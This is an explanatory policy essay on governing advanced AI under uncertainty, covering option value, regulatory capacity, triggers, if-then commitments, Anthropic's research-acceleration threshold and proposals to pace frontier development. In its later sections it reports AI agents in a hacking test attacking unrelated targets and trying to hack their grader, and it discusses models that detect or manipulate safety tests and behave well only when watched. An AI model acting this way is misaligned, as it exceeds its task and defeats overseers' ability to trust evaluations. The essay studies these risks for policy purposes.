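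An owner who ignores the chance to learn compares the average value of each use and commits to the higher one. An owner who waits finds out which use is really better and then picks it. The difference is

option value = E[max(V, D)] − max(E[V], E[D])

where V and D are the later values of the preserved and the developed land, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Option value is never negative, because an owner who waits can always ignore the news. It is zero if waiting brings no news, or if no news could change the decision. Waiting can still be a mistake, since the owner gives up the early income from development.

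Suppose, as a made-up example, that advanced AI has a 0.3 probability of causing harm that costs $200 billion. The government can prevent the harm by restricting AI now, which costs $40 billion. Or it can spend $5 billion on capacity, meaning the staff, tests and legal powers that would let it impose the same restriction later, only if the danger proves real.

| | Danger real, warning in time | Danger real, warning too late | No danger |
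|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Restrict now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Build capacity | 45 | 205 | 5 |

If the warning always comes in time, the expected cost is 0.3 × 200 = 60 for doing nothing, 40 for restricting now, and 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17 for building capacity. Fisher's formula gives the value of keeping the choice open, with the lowest cost in place of the highest benefit. The lowest expected cost is 40 if the government must commit today and 12 if it can decide after learning the truth. The option is worth the difference, 28, and the government should buy the capacity at any price below that.

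If the danger has probability p, capacity has an expected cost of 5 + 40p, which is also lower than that of either alternative whenever p is between about 3 and 88 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the warning arriving in time. A late warning costs 160 more than a timely one, so if the warning is late with probability q, the expected cost of capacity rises to 17 + 0.3 × 160q, or 17 + 48q. Restricting immediately is cheaper once q passes about 0.48.

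A warning can come too late because the tests missed the danger, a company hid it, or politicians saw it and argued for too long. AGI might also arrive before the capacity is ready. On Kokotajlo's forecast, that risk alone makes q about 0.28 for capacity ready by January 2029 and about 0.5 for capacity ready in early 2031. The expected cost is then 30 for the quicker programme and 41 for the slower one, which is slightly worse than the 40 for restricting now. On Ord's forecast, which puts AGI later, the expected costs are about 22 and 27, so both programmes are worthwhile. However, the figure of 40 assumes that a restriction works the day the government chooses it. Most restrictions need a law, which can also come too late, so the real break-even point for q is higher than 0.48.

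### When the prospect of learning calls for caution now

Option value, often cited as an argument for precaution, can also support waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that a country cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, and cannot reverse the warming if it waits. AI policy has the same problem. A start-up that closes because of a licensing rule will not reopen when the government repeals the rule, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it.

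Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge arrives whether or not the development goes ahead. That assumption is only partly true of AI. Researchers can improve their tests while development is paused, but much of what they know about dangerous behaviour comes from watching new models. A complete halt would therefore stop some of the learning meant to justify waiting.

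Expecting to learn more may not justify caution today, even if the knowledge arrives anyway. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that consumes a useful but possibly toxic substance over two periods. Any damage grows with the total amount consumed, and scientists will learn more about the substance before the second period. The paper examines whether a society that expects better science should consume less in the first period.

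They found that the prospect of better science has two opposite effects. People expect to be better off because they will be able to choose more wisely later, which makes them more willing to consume now. But the news could also be very bad, and that risk is a reason to consume less now. Which effect is stronger depends on people's risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike uncertainty, and their prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. When the risk is small, or the damage can take only two values, the prospect of learning is a reason for more caution now if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

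In a standard model of preferences, risk aversion at consumption level x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where γ is a constant that is larger for more cautious people. Prudence is therefore more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear whether γ is below 1. In their simulations, better information reduced the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4 when γ was 0.5, but raised it when γ was 2.

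Irreversibility is a more dependable reason for caution. With γ = 0.5, early consumption fell from 10 to below 2 when the substance was assumed to be impossible to remove once it had built up. With γ = 1, learning alone had no effect, so irreversibility caused the entire fall in consumption. With γ = 2, learning and irreversibility had opposite effects on consumption, and the net result was unclear.

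More evidence about AI is coming, but that does not by itself show whether to restrict now or wait. The best candidates for early restriction are steps that nobody can undo. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is one such step, because anyone can keep a copy. Running the model on the company's own computers is easier to reverse, because the company can switch it off. A government unsure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen could delay publication of the weights and still allow supervised use.

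Option value is also easy to overrate. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which including option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. For AI, too, the size of the harm and the effectiveness of the measure probably matter more than any adjustment for what might be learned later.

### Radical optionality

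*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest proposal to apply this reasoning to AI. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that its military uses will require governments to oversee it in some way, and that building the institutions to do so takes years.

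Most of their measures supply information. Companies would publish their safety policies, report more sensitive matters privately to a government office, and eventually admit outside auditors. Employees who report serious dangers would have legal protection, even if no one has broken a law. Governments would test models themselves, pay for independent testers, and share findings with allies. They would also hire far more technical experts than they need today, and set security standards to stop spies from stealing model weights.

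Winter and Bullock say all this would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, and their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. They estimate it would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. AI companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The administration never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

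The claim is convincing for reports like these and for whistleblower protection. It is weaker for audits, which the essay concedes are "not quite as light-touch". Rivals release new models so often that an audit that delays a release by a month could cost a company a lot. The burden also depends on who has to comply. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models count, since it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. But a small company would then be less sure that the rules would never apply to it.

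Their spending advice is less persuasive. They think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on keeping options open, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome of such an important invention would justify the cost. This is the argument from enormous stakes again, and it can justify any budget for any measure. In the example above, capacity is valuable only up to 28. Money also cannot buy unlimited capacity, because few people can test frontier models and private companies can pay them many times a government salary. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times what the United States gives its equivalent, and Winter and Bullock think even that is much too little.

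Libertarians worry that regulators with the power to restrict AI will use it too readily. In the example, if officials wrongly impose the restriction in a share f of the cases where there is no danger, capacity costs an extra 0.7 × 40 × f, or 28f. If warnings always arrive in time, restricting now is the better choice only when officials are wrong in more than 82 per cent of the harmless cases. With q at 0.3, the figure falls to about 31 per cent. The two kinds of mistake together can therefore make capacity a worse choice than restricting now, even when neither would do so alone.

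A government might also misuse its powers deliberately. For this reason, Winter and Bullock left expanded emergency powers out of their proposal, even though a government might need to act fast in an emergency. They point to the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials abused emergency and wartime powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Most of the measures they kept would help an honest government much more than a dishonest one. Expert testers, for example, would be of little use to a president who wants to jail opponents.

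Winter and Bullock also oppose closing off options by law. In 2025 Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, though it had not passed any federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. They expect federal law to override some state laws eventually, but want Congress to decide on a national rule first.

### Robust measures and resilience

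Sarma and colleagues divide policies in a similar way. Their robust measures are technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. These should stay useful even if AI comes to work on quite different principles, because a skilled evaluator can learn to test a new kind of system. Other policies depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and leaving workers to adjust as jobs change makes sense only if it is not. They want officials to state such assumptions openly, so that officials notice when the evidence starts to contradict those assumptions.

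A measure can be called "robust", however, either because it is useful even if AGI never arrives or because it is worth having as insurance. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a summary of its research programme, includes the question of which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Repairing flaws in hospital software is one, since criminals already attack hospitals. A secret government plan for shutting down a rogue AI is more like insurance. It may well be worth the price, but if AGI never arrives, the money will have gone on a plan that is never used. A finance minister who doubts that AGI is possible should still fund the software repairs, but may reasonably refuse to fund the shutdown plan.

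Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of AGI risk, mainly favour measures that need no forecast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. To prevent fraud, for example, they would rely mainly on email filters and web browsers, because a request to an AI model for a persuasive email can look the same whether a marketer or a criminal will send it. They fear that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because one failure could then affect everyone.

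In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. They want institutions reformed, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Someone who expects early AGI can accept this version more easily, because it does not depend on slow progress.

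Resilience helps most when the warning comes too late, which is when capacity helps least. Suppose the government in the example spends another 10 on resilience, which halves the harm from 200 to 100 if nobody restricts AI in time. With q at 0.5, capacity alone costs 41. Capacity and resilience together cost 15 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100) = 36, which is also less than the cost of restricting now. The extra spending lowers the total cost whenever q is above one third.

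Resilience works only for harms that a society can survive. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but nobody recovers from extinction, and a country may not recover from a coup by whoever controls the most powerful AI. Resilience also takes time to build, since old equipment has to be replaced and vaccines stored. If AI gives attackers new abilities faster than defenders can finish this work, the money will buy less protection than planned.

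In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it is sometimes a mistake for a government to delay spending on defences until a later AI model can quickly design better ones, even if AI turns out to be safe and helpful. They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Some problems will appear, and some opportunities will close, before AI can help with them. For example, new biological weapons might come early, and the first country or company to claim resources in space might keep them.

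This gives planners a way to set priorities among robust measures. They may be able to postpone work on better methods for interpreting models if future AI can do it quickly. A treaty is harder to postpone because governments have to agree to it, and they may be less willing once one of them is clearly ahead. Protecting courts and elections from a person who commands an obedient AI workforce is also harder to postpone. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is strongest if progress becomes extremely fast, because slower progress would give people more time to ask better AI for help before deciding.

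### Economic policies

Economists face the same choice over jobs and taxes. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied long-term scenarios for the American economy that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses, and a larger share of income for the owners of capital. They conclude that policies that work well across different scenarios would be especially valuable because the effects are so uncertain. Google DeepMind similarly reviewed eleven economic policies by how durable each would be across scenarios.

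The economic policies in Amodei's June 2026 essay differ widely on this test. He wants governments to collect better statistics on the jobs AI displaces. This would cost little, and the figures would be just as useful for showing that fears of job losses were exaggerated.

He also suggests wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covers half the gap, a worker who moves from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one receives $7,500 a year. At that rate, the scheme would cost $75 million a year if AI pushed 10,000 people into such moves, and $37.5 billion if it pushed five million. Spending therefore rises with the damage, and nobody has to forecast the damage in advance. But the scheme does nothing for people who find no job, and the government has to be able to raise the money when costs suddenly rise.

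The case for a universal basic income depends much more on when AGI arrives. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3 trillion a year, whether or not AI had taken anyone's job. Amodei proposes long-term income support of this kind only if job losses turn out to be large and permanent. Sarma and colleagues warn that sudden automation of most office work could leave retrained people with no new jobs to move into. A government could prepare for that case cheaply by building a system that can pay every adult and leaving the payments until later. The system would also be useful in a pandemic.

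### What governments have enacted or agreed

Governments have so far adopted mainly the lightest of these measures. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are both transparency laws. Winter and Bullock note that the safety documents these laws require are much like the ones companies were already publishing voluntarily. Companies now can't stop publishing them. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance might not qualify. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass both laws and a third in Illinois.

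Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers write a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it, and in some cases they must send both to the European AI Office. Regulators can learn more from these documents than from public ones, because a company can include details that would help rivals or criminals if published.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the name does not imply that it thinks superhuman systems have arrived. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their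 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord goes further than the state laws because an auditor can check whether a company does what its documents promise. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave it, and the auditors are due a month before the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found a similar gap in a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed in the summer. OpenAI specified in detail how federal law should override state law, but gave much less detail on how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds, and who would make the assessments. The institute concluded that most of what the system needed to work did not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

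### Is transparency still enough?

Amodei supported transparency laws partly because the evidence they produced would help legislators write precise rules later. He now thinks it is time for those rules, because Claude Mythos Preview, a model his company announced in April 2026, showed that AI cyberattacks could seriously threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He expects biological risks soon, and AI systems that escape human control perhaps not long after.

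Amodei's proposal would require a qualified outside body, either a public agency or private testers licensed by the government, to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he does not want to write them yet.

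A month later, Bullock (2026) was still advising governments to avoid over-regulation in the short term. The essay with Winter supports the common worry about premature rules with examples. The United States passed a law on digital home taping in 1992 that personal computers soon made nearly obsolete, while its hands-off approach to the early internet has held up well. Winter and Bullock also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would continue the research. Their warning about fixed definitions also applies to Amodei's compute threshold.

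The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Winter and Bullock support audits and accept that strong rules could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They also note that a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos Preview to the public without warning. A transparency law does not prevent such a release, because a company can publish an honest description of its safety policy and still release a dangerous model.

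Amodei's proposal also has much in common with the capacity in the example, because every large developer pays for a test and the government restricts only the models that fail. Its value therefore depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 5 in every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. The government would block about 14 of every 100 models, and more than nine of those would be safe. If the test failed only 1 per cent of the safe models, the government would block between five and six, and about one would be safe.

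Such a test is most feasible for cybersecurity, because evaluators can set up a practice network and see whether the model breaks in. Loss of control is much harder to test for, since a model may behave well only while it is being watched. That is a good reason to begin with binding rules for cyberattacks, and to give the government power to block models in the other three areas only as the tests for them improve.

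## Setting the conditions that bring in stronger measures

A government that keeps strong powers in reserve has to decide when to use them. If it doesn't decide in advance, ministers may have to do so during a crisis, while companies and campaigners lobby them. It can instead set a trigger in advance, meaning an observable condition that brings a stronger measure into force. The trigger's designers have to choose what to monitor, who monitors it, what level activates the trigger, what happens at that level, and how the measure ends.

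### London's flood plan

Flood defences along the Thames protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. The best known is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that closes when a storm drives a high tide up the river. Replacing it would take decades, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan in 2012 that does not rely on a single forecast. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, explains that the planned heights of the defences stay fixed and only the dates for reaching them change. The agency brings the work forward if projections of sea level rise go up, and can delay it if they go down.

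The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. It also limits the barrier to an average of 50 closures a year, because frequent closures raise the cost of maintenance, leave less time for it and disrupt shipping. By 2021 the barrier had closed nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, or about five times a year, so the agency should know long in advance that closures are approaching the limit.

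The plan's most useful feature for AI policy is how it sets decision dates. An upgraded or new barrier has to be working by 2070. The original plan gave the Environment Agency until 2050 to choose one, but the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought that deadline forward to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval. The 2070 date stayed the same, but the agency had raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30. Until it decides, it is keeping every option open, including some that looked less attractive in 2012.

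According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The plan's hardest test will come in 2040, when a government will have to commit to an expensive project that London will not need for another 30 years. The plan is therefore better evidence of how to design a trigger than of whether politicians will act on one.

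### A trigger for an exponential trend

Planners find the decision point for a steadily rising quantity by subtraction. The sea in the estuary rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate it would rise 11 centimetres in 30 years, so a 30-year project has to start when the sea is 11 centimetres below the dangerous level.

AI time horizons grow by doubling, so planners have to divide instead:

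trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours, a work-month. This figure is invented for the example, and nobody has shown that any particular horizon is dangerous. If the countermeasure takes 12 months to put in place and horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in that time, so the government has to act when the horizon reaches about 17 hours. If horizons double every seven months, it can wait until the horizon reaches 51 hours. The best public models of November 2026, at 27 hours, have passed the first trigger but not the second.

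The table gives the trigger for other lead times. The last row uses 64 months, the time the European Union took from proposing its AI Act to enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94 hours | 124 hours |
| 12 months | 17 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |
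| 64 months | 3 seconds | 18 minutes |

The last row is absurd, since no legislature would have responded to a model that could do three seconds of work by passing a law about month-long tasks. A trigger is useful only for measures that a government can bring in quickly, so the statute, the staff and the tests have to exist beforehand, and the trigger should control only the final step. By shortening the lead time, preparation also makes the dispute over the trend less important. With a lead time of 12 months, one trigger is three times as high as the other, but with three months it is only about a third higher.

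A government that uses the wrong doubling time will act too early or too late. If it acts when horizons reach 17 hours and they then double every seven months, the measure will be ready 11 months before it is needed. If it waits until horizons reach 51 hours and they double every 3.6 months, the measure will be almost six months late. The choice between the two triggers depends on whether 11 months of unnecessary restriction would be worse than almost six months without protection.

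Measurement adds further error. If METR's estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a measured 27 hours might really be 12 or 62, so neither comparison with the triggers is reliable. Infrequent testing adds delay. An evaluator who tests models once a year may discover a crossing 12 months late, so a measure with a 12-month lead time needs the trigger from the 24-month row. Sarma and colleagues, who don't use the formula, also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

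The invented danger level matters as much as the other factors. If the true level were 1,000 hours, both triggers would be six times as high, and today's models would be well below them.

### Choosing the indicator and the person who measures it

A good indicator has to be closely tied to the harm. Time horizons are convenient because they have a known growth rate, but a model could have a long horizon in software and be no help to someone making a pathogen. Code output is easy to measure but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Longer programs that do nothing new could set off a trigger based on that figure.

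Sarma and colleagues offer two examples of triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI agents had already written a web browser and a compiler by March 2026, which seems to meet the first trigger, but a model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails at least half of the tasks that take a person a week. An official applying this trigger would need to know whether one success is enough. To apply the second, officials would first have to agree on what "substantially" means and how to count research.

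AI companies hold most of the data on how far AI has automated their research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and people are poor at judging such things. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to agree on standard measurements, but expect each to hesitate to go first because publishing the figures could attract regulators and help rivals.

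The trigger should also include conditions for ending the measure. London can postpone building its walls if the sea rises more slowly, but an AI capability does not go away once a company has it. A restriction would instead have to end because of evidence that the danger level was set too low, for example, or that defences are now good enough. An expiry date would also help limit the effect of a false alarm. The restriction could lapse after two years unless the regulator published reasons to renew it.

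### If-then commitments

AI companies began adopting triggers in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise a would-be attacker well enough that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting this advice. It must also store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it should not even keep the model.

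People who disagree about timelines can accept the same commitment to add safeguards when a capability arrives. Someone who expects the capability soon also expects the safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the company to spend little beyond the cost of testing.

The testing is difficult, however. The most direct experiment would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon, but that would be too dangerous. Researchers can have them work with a harmless microbe instead, but this is slow and expensive, so most evaluators in 2024 used simpler tests, such as questions about biology. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that can may still be little use in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore suggested introducing the safeguards when tests show that a model is getting close to the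 dangerous capability, before it clearly has it.

By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have them by early 2025. Under its policy at the time, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk was still "critical".

Anthropic's policy originally worked in a similar way. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy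 now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic can reach it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

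- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at double the normal rate. The normal rate is the fastest it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.
- Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate makes it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

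On 6 November, the day after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The public evidence does not quite settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the main published estimate of the speed-up is slightly below two, with a wide margin of error, and Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continued pace to AI.

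Anthropic's own statements changed quickly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for the company's share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

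A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The word "expect" serves the same purpose as the early decision date in the London plan. Benchmark scores describe finished models, and researchers did the work behind them months before, so a company that waited to observe a doubling would respond late. But the Environment Agency works from published projections that anyone can check, whereas Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

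Anthropic's share sale gives sceptics another reason for doubt, since investors may well pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses the redacted evidence alongside the sale, in which Anthropic hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. But a company can get into legal trouble for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose the crossing even if it would have preferred not to.

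### What the crossing changed

For this threshold, the policy lists work that Anthropic plans to do, but the company did not have to stop anything. The planned work includes ambitious research on security, systematic tests of how Anthropic's models behave, and complete records of important AI development. AI will search these records for security threats and for suspicious conduct by employees or AI systems.

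Anthropic had finished one item before the announcement. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system was meant to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses, and it was due by January 2027. A trigger with a realistic lead time should likewise ensure that the protection is ready before the threshold is reached.

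The other consequences are less clear. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic (2026) updated that page on 2 December, but the July version of the policy was still in force.

Crossing the threshold should also trigger outside review. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic redacts important parts of the public version, at least one independent reviewer must see the full report and publish comments. But Anthropic based its determination about the threshold on future models and says that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, so it is uncertain whether any current model makes the review compulsory. The next report is due by February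 2027, six months after the last.

Under the policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is already containing the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition holds.

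### Whether anyone will act

Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, and that plans based on forecasts rarely emerge unless senior officials organise the work. Officials could easily underuse triggers too. The triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose are cautious, since they would make officials reassess their assumptions but would not automatically impose a measure.

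An automatic trigger prevents delay, but it also leaves no chance to notice that the indicator was misleading. One compromise is for the measure to take effect unless a minister stops it and publishes the reasons. Someone would then have to defend the decision not to act. Anthropic's case shows why this default matters. When the company announced that it had met a serious threshold, the policy prescribed no immediate restriction, so the company could still largely decide what would follow.

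### Tests that give the wrong answer

A developer can influence the results of tests on its own AI. If reaching a certain capability level would delay a profitable product, the developer has a reason not to look hard for that capability. Karnofsky warns that a model may seem harmless until someone words the request differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. A model may also seem more capable than it is if it has memorised similar problems. The usual remedy is to have skilled testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, using questions that have never been public. It would be better still if the testers' pay and reputation did not depend on the result.

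A model may interfere with its own safety tests. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot guarantee its models will keep meeting the industry standard for guarding against AI sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". It adds that by the time AI does much of a company's research, AI may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety, so reviewers should consider that the evidence might have been tampered with.

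This is a serious problem for tests of how a model would behave if nobody were watching, but less serious for an indicator based on real work. A model that does much of a company's programming cannot easily hide that it can program, and it would have to distort many separate measurements to conceal a doubling in the pace of research. A government can also put the burden of proof on the developer once a model passes a certain level of general ability, and treat a suspiciously poor score as a reason for more testing.

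### Thresholds that move

Anthropic has often changed its rules as its models came close to triggering them. In October 2024 it dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not establish how large a buffer should be. It also decided that models able to copy themselves and operate independently did not call for stronger protection, and reduced that threshold to a checkpoint. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that level. It revised the threshold for AI-accelerated research in April 2026 and again in July, four months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

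Each change came with a reason, and some of the reasons are good. The July revision clarified a case in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. The change made the threshold harder to reach, but the company still announced that it had been crossed.

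Removing the promise to pause was a much larger change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic did give that warning, but a commitment that can be dropped when competitors don't match it gives little protection in an industry this competitive.

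*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a more radical criticism, judging companies by conditions they never adopted. It lists conditions for a pause that someone might have proposed in 2020, such as AI showing signs of deception or pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on the list, so companies should pause now. The argument's weakness is that it relies on conditions chosen in hindsight. "Signs of deception" could also cover anything from a lie in a contrived experiment to a plan to escape, so a trigger needs a stated level as well as an indicator.

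Some changes should be allowed, because people will learn more about which capabilities are dangerous. The Environment Agency also changes its dates, but the fixed heights make it obvious when it has given itself more time. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. A regulator could set stricter rules, such as requiring an outside body to agree to any change that makes a threshold harder to reach, and applying the old threshold to every model already in training.

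## Deciding whether to slow development

Proposals range from delaying advanced AI by a few weeks to banning it, so a government has to decide both whether to slow development and by how much.

### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so someone unsure whether one was needed yet could still sign.

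Amodei called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, just as they could learn little about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now study how AI goes wrong in today's models, and he believes even an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

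Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet.

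*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. Its most direct measure for slowing development is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. Government agencies could also block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

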